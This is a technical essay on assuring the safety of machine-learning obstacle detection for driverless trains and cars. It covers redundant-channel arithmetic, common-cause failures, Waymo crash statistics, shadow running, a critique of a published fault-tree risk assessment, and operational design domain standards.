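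The arrangement is popular because developers can write and verify the checker by established methods and retrain the model without reopening the main safety argument. The safety case claims no credit for the model, but this hardly matters for planning, because the checker's rule is complete once the obstacles' positions are known.

To check a perception model that reports "no person ahead", conventional software would have to detect people itself, and nobody could write rules for that task. A city car can partly avoid this problem. Its braking distance at 50 km/h is about 14 m, and at that range a lidar records many points from a pedestrian, so a conventional program can brake for any solid object in the path without classifying it. A regional train would have to do the same at more than a kilometre, where a lidar records few points or none from a person. A conventional checker can enforce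 the train's speed limit, but it cannot supervise the detection of a distant person. The model therefore has to be either one of several detection channels or the only means of detection, and in both roles the safety case depends on how well it performs.

### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose a train has a camera channel and a lidar channel, each of which misses 1% of obstacles, and it brakes if either one reports something. If the misses are independent, the share of obstacles that both channels miss is

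0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Two channels that each fail in 1% of encounters thus produce a function that fails in 0.01%, a hundred times less often than either channel alone. To show a 0.01% failure rate directly, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, whereas 300 are enough to show 1%.

However, some conditions defeat both channels at once. Fog scatters laser light as well as daylight. Annotators who skipped crouching people in the camera images may have skipped them in the lidar data too. Engineers usually model this by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's misses has a common cause and that the rest are independent. With a miss rate *p* per channel, the joint rate is

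β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

If β is 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the figure for independent failures. More than nine-tenths of this probability comes from the common cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Obstacles that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

The difference can decide whether the train meets its target. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows this train a joint miss rate of 0.1%. Independent channels would easily meet that limit, but channels with 10% of their misses from a common cause would narrowly exceed it, at 0.108%. A third channel subject to the same common cause would barely help, lowering the joint rate only to 0.100%.

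The 10% is an assumption. Engineers often use values of up to about 10% for electronic hardware, but those values describe failing parts, and there is no obvious reason why they should hold for trained models. Channels can also fail together without a single event causing it, because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. Suppose a tenth of all obstacles appear at dusk, and each channel misses 10% of those and none of the rest. Each channel then misses 1% of obstacles overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. But even if their misses at dusk are independent of each other, both channels miss 1% of the obstacles at dusk, which is 0.1% of all obstacles and ten times that figure.

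Showing by testing alone that two channels fail independently takes a large number of encounters. If the camera channel misses 30 obstacles in 3,000 encounters and the lidar channel detects all 30, the rule from the previous section means that the lidar's miss rate on obstacles the camera misses could still be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying that by the camera's 1% miss rate gives an upper limit of 0.1% for joint misses. Testing the pair as a single unit, with 3,000 encounters and no joint miss, gives the same limit of 3/3,000. Without more testing, a stronger claim needs reasons to expect the channels to fail differently, such as sensors that work on different physical principles or separately labelled data. Tests can then concentrate on conditions known to defeat one channel, where joint misses would be most likely.

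The railway group at Dagstuhl listed redundancy between different kinds of sensor, with their different detection ranges, as one solution. The safety case needs to account for these ranges. If the lidar reaches 300 m and the camera 1,500 m, the train has two channels only for the last 300 m before an obstacle, which is too short a distance to stop from 160 km/h.

By the same reasoning, a model added to an existing radar channel contributes to safety only by detecting obstacles that the radar misses. A model that detects 99% of all obstacles might detect only half of the ones the radar misses. Adding it would then halve the number of missed obstacles instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

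### The cost in false alarms

A voter that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle also brakes for every false alarm from either channel. If each channel would brake needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the train brakes needlessly about twice in that time, or slightly less often if some false alarms coincide. Requiring both channels to agree removes most false alarms, but then the train fails to brake whenever either channel misses an obstacle, and the miss rate rises to almost 2%.

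Three channels with a majority vote are a compromise. If all misses are independent, the train fails to brake for 0.03% of obstacles, and a single faulty channel can't stop the train. Misses with a common cause raise that rate here too. The Dagstuhl group on low-level control discussed common-mode failures and the balance between safety and availability (whether the vehicle can keep running). In a two-channel design, the choice of voter largely determines that balance. An assessor who gives credit for the lower miss rate therefore has to check the false alarm rate of the same voter, not one measured on each channel alone.

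### Translating a claim into logic

Besides channels, another safety measure around a model is a post-processor, a conventional program that corrects the model's output before the vehicle uses it. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) rewrote each claim of an argument for such a post-processor in formal logic and checked whether the conclusion followed.

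Cheng and colleagues give the example of a camera model that draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian. Developers usually score the box by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with a higher score can be less safe. A box that covers only the left 60% of a pedestrian scores 0.6, while a box two and a half times the pedestrian's size that surrounds them completely scores 0.4. If the car steers right up to the edge of the box, it would hit the pedestrian in the first case but not the second. They therefore propose a safety-aware metric, in which a detection counts as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

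Developers use this metric to design the post-processor. They run the trained model on the training images and measure how far they would have to stretch each box to cover its label. In the worked example, the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. In service, the post-processor stretches every box by these factors, so developers do not need to retrain the model.

The informal argument had one goal and two supporting claims. The goal was that, within the ODD, the stretched boxes safely cover the pedestrian. In logic it becomes:

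∀*d*: ODD(*d*) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(*d*)), ground_truth(*d*))

In words, for every image *d* from the ODD, the boxes from the neural network (DNN), once enlarged, cover the pedestrians' true positions. One supporting claim was that stretching is sufficient on the training data:

∀*d*: Training(*d*) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(*d*)), label(*d*))

The other was that the training data faithfully represent the ODD. The supporting claim is about labels, and nothing in the argument connected it to the goal, which is about people, though a reader would probably accept the informal version. To prove the goal with PVS, a program for checking formal proofs, the researchers had to add the hidden assumption that every label in the training data covers the actual pedestrian, which is false if an annotator leaves an outstretched arm outside the label. They also had to state that if A covers B and B covers C, then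 A covers C.

The gap also affects numerical confidence. Some methods calculate confidence in the goal from the confidence in each supporting claim. If confidence in both original claims were 100%, such a method could return 100% for a goal that did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these figures are at best upper bounds.

To make the proof work, the researchers defined "faithfully represent" to mean that whatever holds for the model on all training images also holds on all images in the ODD. They call this condition extremely strong, and no real perception component is likely to meet it. The claim about stretching also fails if the model overlooks a single pedestrian in the training data, because there is then no box to stretch. Larger boxes also cause more needless braking. On a railway, the stretched box of a person beside the neighbouring track could reach into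 the train's own path. The proof is useful mainly because it shows an assessor which assumptions the claimed benefit depends on.

### From model errors to accidents

Proving a claim about bounding boxes does not by itself establish a claim about accidents. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two sample claims from an earlier safety case template. One was that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other was that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template had no argument linking the two figures.

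Their own method starts from pairs of a driving situation and a pattern of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the detector misses an approaching car for long enough that the waiting car sets off. To limit the crash rate from this pair, the safety case needs limits on how often the situation arises, how often the error pattern occurs in it, and how often the combination ends in a crash. The company does this for every hazardous pair and adds up the crash rates. The total is valid only if the list of pairs is complete and, in the basic version, all other components work as designed.

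For a train, the method implies that testers should measure how often the model misses a person for five seconds on end, rather than the share of images with a miss. The example safety case allowed five seconds for detection, which is fifty images at ten images per second. A single missed image is usually harmless, because a train at 160 km/h travels only 4.4 m before the next one. The share of missed images is a poor guide to how often the model misses fifty in a row. A model that misses 10% of images at random almost never does so, whereas one that misses 1% could do so many times if its misses come in clusters.

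Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, doubts that measured failure rates alone can support the claim. A test estimates the true rate only if its inputs reflect how often each situation occurs in service, and nobody knows that distribution exactly for a complex environment. He also wants evidence about the model's weaknesses and how well the surrounding measures compensate for them.

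### Waymo's crash record

For road vehicles, companies can use a different kind of evidence, the number of crashes in a fleet already in service. Waymo has the largest such record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

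| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

Waymo publishes the reductions. Most of the counts and all of the intervals were calculated from its rounded figures, treating the human rate as exact. Even the low end of the widest interval is a large reduction, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the figure for serious crashes is based on only three crashes. Waymo leaves a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain a police report in time, and three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

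The company's own researchers designed the comparison, but published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The crash counts come from reports that American law requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also did an independent study. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

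Both studies' results favour Waymo, but they differ on San Francisco. Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while IIHS finds only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, IIHS found a slightly higher rate for Waymo, on a small sample. Both results can be correct because the studies count different kinds of crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that cities may be inconsistent about which crashes count as reportable. Anyone who used one city's percentage in a safety case would need to explain these differences.

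Much of the dispute concerns the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably works against the company. It adjusts for where its cars drive within each city but not for the time of day. Both the Waymo and human data exclude freeways and include little driving in snow.

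The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA considers the human driver far too low a standard. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate, but it compares its cars with a model of an attentive driver before release. The published record is therefore evidence of a positive risk balance, but it doesn't show whether the cars meet the stricter standard of a competent and careful driver.

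Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the Waymo car didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened after June, so there were at least two deaths in the period, compared with about three expected over 271 million miles at the national average used by Kalra and Paddock. Their calculation required 275 million miles without any death, regardless of fault. The fleet has driven almost that far, but the deaths mean it hasn't met the condition.

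### Why the record does not validate a component

The crash record reflects how the whole vehicle performs in its service areas, which depends on the cameras, lidars, radars, models, planning software, maps and brakes, and on the company's decisions about where and when to run. If an update made the camera model miss twice as many pedestrians but the lidar channel detected all of the additional ones, the crash rate would stay the same even though the camera model had become much worse. Good driving can also lower the crash rate without any improvement in detection. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that IIHS found other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. Smoother braking is a likelier cause than better recognition of pedestrians.

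The record also begins in September 2020, so it combines many versions of the software. One version could have a serious fault even if the average crash rate over six years is low, and Waymo has had to recall software over specific faults. Waymo does not claim that the comparison shows its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement in its safety case before each release, then uses the crash record to check whether the judgement was sound.

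Even so, the record is good evidence that a vehicle can depend heavily on trained models and still injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same streets. That is hard to reconcile with a blanket assumption that such models make a vehicle more dangerous. But a railway can't use the record to work out the miss rate of a different model that detects objects a kilometre down a track.

### What a railway could measure

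No railway has a comparable driverless fleet on open passenger lines, and starting one to collect the data would be irresponsible. A railway could instead use shadow running, in which the obstacle detection function runs on ordinary trains with no access to the brakes while a driver drives as usual. Engineers then compare the function's output with what the driver did.

Shadow mode, in which the function runs alongside a human driver without controlling the vehicle, would suit rail better than road. If the function in a car would have braked or swerved, engineers have to guess how other road users would have reacted. A train can't swerve, and its braking follows known physics, so they can calculate fairly reliably where it would have stopped if it had braked at the moment of detection. The driver and the function also meet the same obstacles in the same light, which allows a fair comparison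 that simulator studies and accident lists can't provide.

The time needed to collect 300 encounters with obstacles depends on what counts as an obstacle. A hundred trains running 20 hours a day accumulate 2,000 hours of operation daily. If a dangerous obstacle appears once every 10,000 hours, collecting 300 encounters takes about four years. If animals and fallen branches also count, and something appears every 900 hours, as in the accident list that Lahneche and colleagues analysed, it takes four and a half months. But good results with deer and branches are only limited evidence of how well the system handles children.

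Comparing the function with the driver may require far fewer encounters than estimating an absolute miss rate, because only the cases where the two differ matter. If there are five cases in which only one of them detects the obstacle in time, and it is the function every time, the probability of that result would be 1 in 32 if the two were equally good. That would support a claim that the function is better than drivers on those lines, without showing how much better. Such a comparison would fit the legal route of comparison with a reference system if authorities accept the driver as one.

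Obstacles that both the driver and the function overlook are the weak point, because they leave no record unless the train hits them. Their number can be estimated from the overlap between what the two notice. If the driver notices 80 obstacles, the function 90, and both notice the same 75, the estimated total is 80 × 90 / 75 = 96. They noticed 95 between them, so only one seems to be missing. Like the calculation for two channels, this estimate assumes that the two miss obstacles independently. If drivers and cameras both struggle to see people in grey coats at dusk, the true number is higher. Staging obstacles at known positions could test this, provided the driver does not know when to expect them.

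Shadow running gives clearer evidence about false alarms, since every hour of ordinary service tests for them. Engineers can also record each channel separately during shadow running, which provides the component-level data that a fleet's crash rate lacks.

### Whether an unexplained model should earn credit

At Dagstuhl, Thierry Lecomte described the cautious position taken in rail, where AI is discouraged for the most critical functions because nobody can explain its output. He said a safety demonstration has to convince an independent expert and cover everything that can fail, including errors in the specification, the hardware and the description of the environment. His company supports these demonstrations with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, data and whole systems. Such proofs need a complete specification, which a trained model does not have.

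This objection has substance, because an explanation gives the expert a reason to expect that results will hold outside the tests, as physics does for the brake trials. When a model detects 300 dummies, nobody knows whether it responds to the human shape or to the contrast between the dummy's clothes and the ballast. Its results with real people would be very different depending on which it uses.

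The opposing position is that measured performance and a suitable architecture can justify crediting a machine learning component with making the system safer. Train drivers are an imperfect precedent. No examiner can explain how a driver's brain recognises a cow, yet railways give drivers responsibility on the basis of training, exams and supervised service. But examiners know from long experience how people fail, and drivers' weaknesses vary, while all trains running the same model share its weaknesses. Burton's combination of failure rates, analysis of weaknesses and compensating measures is one way to make up for these differences. The automotive group at Dagstuhl went further and suggested redundancy and independence assumptions as ways to make machine learning more explainable.

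Both sides usually give too little weight to how low a miss rate is being claimed. For a miss rate of 1%, the target chosen in the safe.trAIn project, 300 independent and representative encounters are enough, and a lack of explanation seems a weak reason to ignore them. For 0.01%, testers would need 30,000, so the company will almost certainly multiply the miss rates of two channels instead. It then has to explain why the channels fail in different situations, which is difficult if nobody knows why either of them fails. An assessor could reasonably give full credit for the measured 1% and much less for the independence, for instance by accepting 0.11% for the pair instead of 0.01%.

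Refusing to credit a machine learning component with any safety benefit can also keep a useful safeguard out of service. On a train that still has a driver, a model that can only add braking can't prevent the driver from stopping, and it may detect some people the driver misses. Its false alarms are a drawback, and drivers may watch the track less carefully once they trust it. Trials of the driver and model together can measure both effects, even if no one can explain how the model works.

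## Worked calculation: obstacle detection for a driverless freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) combine six image channels that each miss 4% of obstacles. They give full credit for independence between the channels, which a cautious assessor would not, and calculate one dangerous failure in about three billion operating hours. Their target is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. They argue that a GoA 4 freight train running on open track at up to 120 km/h could meet this target with cameras alone.

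### The fault tree and the two-channel module

The hazard is that the function reports "no obstacle" when an obstacle is within its range. A fault tree starts from an event like this and works backwards to the smaller faults that could cause it.

The calculation leaves out everything that conventional technology already does. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) explain in a follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, that the signalling system keeps other trains off the track, so the function only has to find unexpected objects. Conventional software then selects the service brakes if the obstacle is far away, since it may still move, and the emergency brakes if it is close.

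The function consists of modules, each with two channels. Each channel has its own camera, processor, power supply and wiring. Channel n interprets its images with a neural network, while channel c uses conventional image processing without machine learning. If either channel reports an obstacle, a voter passes the report on, and if the channels give different distances, it passes on the shorter one. If the channels contradict each other for long, the voter also reports a fault.

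A module can therefore fail dangerously in two main ways. Both channels may miss the obstacle at once, because something has blinded both cameras or because both perception components overlook it. Or one channel may report the obstacle, but a momentary hardware fault makes the voter lose the report. Gleirscher and colleagues exclude hardware and software design errors from the tree because they require both to be developed to SIL 4. That leaves random hardware faults and obstacles that a perception component systematically fails to recognise.

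Channel c is a weak point in the design. It is bold to assume that conventional software will miss only 4% of people at several hundred metres when there are no workable rules for recognising them. Gleirscher and colleagues would also accept a second neural network with different training, but two networks are more likely to miss the same obstacles than a network and conventional software are.

Their notation can mislead readers who know the usual one. They call the module "2oo2", for "two out of two", because the voter accepts the results only if both channels agree. If they disagree, the system falls back to the safe side, so one report of an obstacle is enough to brake. Safety engineers more often count the channels needed to trigger the safety action, and would call this module "1oo2". In that usage, a 2oo2 module brakes only when both channels report an obstacle. If each channel misses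 4% of obstacles and the channels fail independently, that module would miss almost 8% of obstacles, while the one in the paper would miss 0.16%.

### The coupon-collector test

To estimate how often channel n misses obstacles, testers must sample from an almost endless variety of images. To make this manageable, Gleirscher and colleagues divide the images into classes and draw samples until every class has appeared.

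The network itself determines these classes. One obstacle image can be morphed gradually into another, and the researchers measure the length of that path by how much the network's output changes along it. Two images belong to the same class if they are connected by a path of length zero, along which the output does not change. They belong to different classes if every path between them passes through images that the network labels "no obstacle". Finding the classes takes differential geometry, with each layer of the network treated as a smooth function.

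The sampling follows the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to complete a series when each packet contains one random card. If a random draw belongs to class *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of draws is

*E*(*X*) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−*p*₁*x*)) (1 − e^(−*p*₂*x*)) … (1 − e^(−*pₗx*))] d*x*,

where *l* is the number of classes. The product in the formula is the chance that all classes have appeared by time *x* if draws arrive at random, one per unit of time on average.

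For ten equally likely classes, the integral reduces to 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29 draws on average. Early draws nearly always produce a new class, but once nine classes have appeared, the tenth takes another ten draws on average. Testers need 51 draws for a 95% chance of seeing all ten. If one class is rare, with a probability of 1%, and the other nine have 11% each, the average rises to about 104 draws.

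The testers repeat such runs many times and estimate each class's probability from them. They then suppose that the network has a blind spot, a further group of obstacle images that it labels "no obstacle", and that a random draw falls into it with some small probability *pᵤ*. They calculate how much more testing would almost certainly reveal it. If the extra runs don't reveal one, they conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that no blind spot of that size exists. They test channel c the same way, except that a class there is the set of images that take the same path through the program.

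Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this test to counting misses because counting takes too many images when the error rate is very small. They cite an estimate of 10¹³ samples for an error probability of 10⁻¹². But this test is unlikely to need fewer images, because ruling out a blind spot with probability *pᵤ* at 95% confidence still takes about 3/*pᵤ* independent draws, the same as for any other miss rate. The rest of the calculation doesn't need tiny error rates anyway. It uses 4% per channel, which 75 independent encounters without a miss would support. The real benefit of the test is that it makes testers try every kind of image the network treats as distinct.

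That variety depends on how the network groups images, and Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks often group images differently from humans. One class might contain both cows and cars, while people in grey coats could be spread over several classes and partly over the blind spot. Drawing one image from every class therefore wouldn't show that the network recognises people in grey coats. Their revised test also divides classes by type of obstacle and by whether the network's answer is right, so that misses form separate classes. They then add the measured probability of a miss to the probability of an undiscovered class, which gives a more careful estimate.

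The test also needs a large database of obstacles on tracks from which testers can draw independent samples. The resulting probabilities are those of the database, which may differ from those on the line. If people lying between the rails make up one image in 100,000 in the database but one obstacle in 100 on the line, the testers will probably never draw such an image and will still conclude that the set is complete.

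Gleirscher and colleagues don't apply the test to a trained network, and they leave the question of how much effort it takes to later work. Each run takes about 7,500 draws on average for a thousand equally likely classes, and about 14 million for a million classes. Retraining produces new classes, so the testers have to start again.

### The test for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the channels' hardware is independent because it is physically separated. They consider weather the only unavoidable common cause of failure, and they expect the cameras to detect it. In fog, consecutive images are identical and show no shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like white noise. At least one channel should detect this and report a fault, which leads to an emergency stop.

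This works for a camera that sees nothing. Light mist is harder, because it can hide a person 600 m away while leaving the nearby ballast sharp. At night, headlights may likewise light up the near track but not the person. In both cases the images look normal, and every camera on the train misses the same person. Gleirscher and colleagues don't discuss darkness. The University of Bremen describes a railway project, SMART2, that adds thermal, night-vision and short-wave infrared cameras to the ordinary one and chooses among them according to weather and light. Peleska and colleagues write that no available technology is reliable enough to detect obstacles alone, although they still claim that cameras alone can meet the target.

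Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the perception components. Testers run both channels on the same images and use an existing method to identify the pixels that were essential for each channel's answer. They then use a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two things vary together, to see whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. In an example from Peleska and colleagues, one channel recognises a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

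The weakest step in the argument is the one from different pixels to independent misses. One channel may detect a car by its wheels and the other by its grille, but a low sun behind the car can hide both. The test could also reject good pairs of channels. If a person stands at the left edge of an image, the explanations for two good channels will both highlight pixels there, so the explanations are related even if the channels' misses are independent.

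Counting joint misses would be a more direct check. In 10,000 independent encounters, two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles should both miss about 16 if they fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's misses had a common cause, the expected count would be about 53, which is easy to tell apart from 16. Even a good result would apply only to conditions like those in the sample. For example, a database with few images from dusk would not reveal joint misses at dusk.

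### The Markov model

The next step is to calculate a probability from the fault tree using a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states and the rates at which it moves between them. Each move depends only on the current state. The model here covers one processing cycle, in which the environment supplies either an obstacle or degraded images. Each channel records an image, interprets it and sends the result to the voter, and each of these steps can fail with a given probability. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end with "no obstacle" and no fault report.

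Gleirscher and colleagues leave the miss rates of the two channels as symbols, so an engineer can later insert measured values into the resulting formula. In their example, they use 4% for each channel. They chose this value in light of published results suggesting that neither kind of image processing currently gets below 2%.

The hazard arises mainly when both channels miss the obstacle, which has a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Other sequences add very little. Only one channel misses the obstacle in about 7.7% of cases, and this leads to the hazard only if the voter also fails at that moment. If the voter fails once in a million cycles (an invented figure), this adds less than 10⁻⁷ to the 0.0016. Gleirscher and colleagues also conclude that the failure probability of a module is practically the product of the two miss rates. An assessor can therefore check the result by hand, but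 the model contributes little evidence of its own because it assumes that the channels are independent.

For miss rates from 2% to 10%, the paper gives a module failure probability between 0.0016 and 0.005, but the product ranges from 0.0004 to 0.01. The follow-up report lowers the bottom of the paper's range to 0.0001, which doesn't match the product either.

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate an hourly rate by assuming two events a day, counting both obstacles and degraded images. One module then fails dangerously 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which Peleska and colleagues corrected. With either figure, the failure rate of a single module is about a thousand times the target.

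The calculation also treats each obstacle as one processing cycle, although the follow-up report assumes ten cycles per second. The 4% must therefore be the share of obstacles that a channel fails to detect in time to brake, not the miss rate per image.

### Three modules and a voter

The full function combines three modules into what Gleirscher and colleagues call a 3oo3 system. The train continues only if all three modules agree that the track is clear, and any disagreement makes it brake. A dangerous failure requires all three to miss the obstacle, so the hazard rate is

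2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

nearly 300 times lower than the target. Two modules would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ and just fail.

The formula multiplies six miss rates, so if the assumed miss rate is wrong by some factor, the result is wrong by that factor to the sixth power. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes. The last two rows go beyond the paper and assume that some obstacles are invisible to every camera on the train.

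| Change from the example | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None (4% misses per channel, one event every 12 hours) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2% misses per channel | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 8% misses per channel | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ten times as many events | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One obstacle in 100,000 invisible to all cameras | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One obstacle in 1,000 invisible to all cameras | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the paper's formula, the hazard rate is most sensitive to the channels' miss rate. Doubling the miss rate multiplies the hazard rate by 64, while doubling the number of events only doubles it. However, the function meets the target as long as every channel misses no more than about 10% of obstacles, which few readers would find demanding.

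The independence assumption matters far more than either input. With an event every 12 hours, the target allows the complete function to miss about one obstacle in 830,000. If more obstacles than that are invisible to all six cameras, the function fails the target however good its perception components are. Mist and darkness could easily be more frequent than that. Testers would need 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss to demonstrate the limit directly, so the safety case has to rely on the independence test, which can't support such a strong claim.

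Gleirscher and colleagues also use a rule from EN 50129 under which a system with such modules need not detect three simultaneous faults. The rule depends on how often each module fails, and they apply it to misses by trained models. But they note in their conclusion that the standard accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and imperfect training causes systematic faults.

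The three-module design also causes needless stops, because a false alarm from any one of the six channels stops the train. If each channel raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours, a train running around the clock stops needlessly about once a week. The 2023 paper gives no false alarm rates. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) shows how serious the problem can become. In its simulation, a neural network for detecting signals reported so many stop signals that weren't there that the train never got close enough to a real one for a clear view. The researchers added a conventional program to check the network's detections, but in some situations it rejected many correct ones. Recognising signals is a different task from detecting obstacles, but both designs stop the train when there is doubt.

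### Conditions and follow-up work

Gleirscher and colleagues attach several conditions to their claim that such a function could be certified today. The train must carry freight and run at no more than 120 km/h, because they found no reliable failure rates for camera systems at higher speeds. The function needs at least three independent modules, and developers must build its hardware and software to SIL 4. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend checking before the main tests that small changes to an image don't make the network overlook an obstacle. The European railway standards aren't sufficient for certification, so the researchers want assessors to use ANSI/UL 4600 as well, which takes account of faults from imperfect training. But that standard sets no numerical targets, so assessors can't use it to confirm that 10⁻⁷ is the right one.

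*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* was peer-reviewed for an ACM workshop in October 2023. The follow-up report, published that December, narrows the claim. Trains with dangerous goods would need a driver to control or supervise them. Peleska and colleagues think no one can yet assure high-speed passenger trains at GoA 4, but they consider metro trains on open lines feasible. They also say that railway experts found the input probabilities plausible. This is some reassurance about the 4%, but expert opinion on single channels is weak evidence of how often six of them fail together.

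### The same calculation for a city car

A city car has an easier task in one respect, because it doesn't need to detect people as far away. Freight trains need between 500 m and more than 2 km to stop, according to Ciric, Pavlovic and colleagues, while a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m. At such short range, each channel should miss far fewer people, and radar and lidar could replace some of the cameras.

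The car, however, meets people and vehicles all the time. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 60 encounters per hour in which a miss would be dangerous. The six channels from the example would then fail 60 × 0.0016³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is above the target. If misses were independent, cutting each channel's miss rate from 4% to 3.4% would be enough to meet the target, even though the car has 720 times as many encounters as the train. But the share of people whom all channels may miss together shrinks by the full factor of 720, to about one in 600 million.

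The voter would also make a car brake unnecessarily. In about 0.5% of encounters, at least one module would overlook a road user whom another reports. A train should brake in that case, because something really is on the track. But a car can pass most pedestrians without stopping, and at 60 encounters per hour these disagreements alone would cause an emergency stop every three and a half hours. Cars behind it may not stop in time. A car therefore needs a voter that takes into account where the disputed object is and slows the car gradually where there is room. The simple formula does not describe such a voter.

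A car's frequent encounters do make its channels easier to test. One car driving continuously would have 10,000 encounters in a week, enough for the count of joint misses described above. A hundred freight trains, each running 20 hours a day with one event every 12 hours of running, would need two months to reach that number, and some of those events would be fog.

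## Describing the operating environment and measuring test coverage

Ten thousand encounters with obstacles support a claim only about the conditions in which they took place. To address the third problem on the Dagstuhl list, sufficient coverage of environmental conditions, the company must therefore define the conditions in which the train or car will run, called the operational design domain (ODD), and then show that its training data and tests contain enough of them. If the ODD is as vague as "normal weather", a thousand sunny images could pass for full coverage.

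An ODD limits the safety case only if the vehicle stays inside it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* presents four generic strategies for ensuring this in road vehicles. A train has fewer options than a car when conditions worsen, because it can't pull over if fog forms between stations. With the braking rate and five-second detection time used earlier, a regional train with 300 m of visibility must slow to about 66 km/h to be able to stop within that distance. A rail ODD is therefore more useful if it ties the permitted speed to visibility than if it sets one fixed limit for each. H and colleagues similarly write that safe operating limits shift when a system changes mode.

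### Writing an ODD

Road engineers have a standard structure for describing the operational design domain (ODD), which the British standards body BSI published in 2020 as PAS 1883. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) builds on it. Conditions fall into three groups: scenery, such as road layout and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is everything the vehicle may meet in the real place. The target operational domain is larger, and the vehicle has no confirmed behaviour in the parts of it that fall outside the ODD.

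Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024), in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, adapt this structure to railways. They add a fourth group, operational conditions, for tasks other than driving, such as supervising doors, talking to the dispatcher and checking the train. They also add hail, temperature, humidity, the train control system and accident debris, such as a hanging overhead line.

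The standard gives many attributes numerical classes. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 mm and heavy up to 50 mm. Daylight means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon adopt these classes unchanged, which is not always appropriate. Snowfall counts as light as long as visibility exceeds 1 km, but the regional train in the example safety case needs 1,460 m to detect a person and stop. It might therefore not be able to stop in time in some snow that the standard calls light.

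Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon would probably object to the example. They consider onboard perception applicable only where trains run on sight, as in shunting yards, or in special cases such as entering a station, because braking distances elsewhere often exceed sensor range. In other situations, the train could still sound its horn or report a collision. The safe.trAIn project aimed to go beyond these limited uses.

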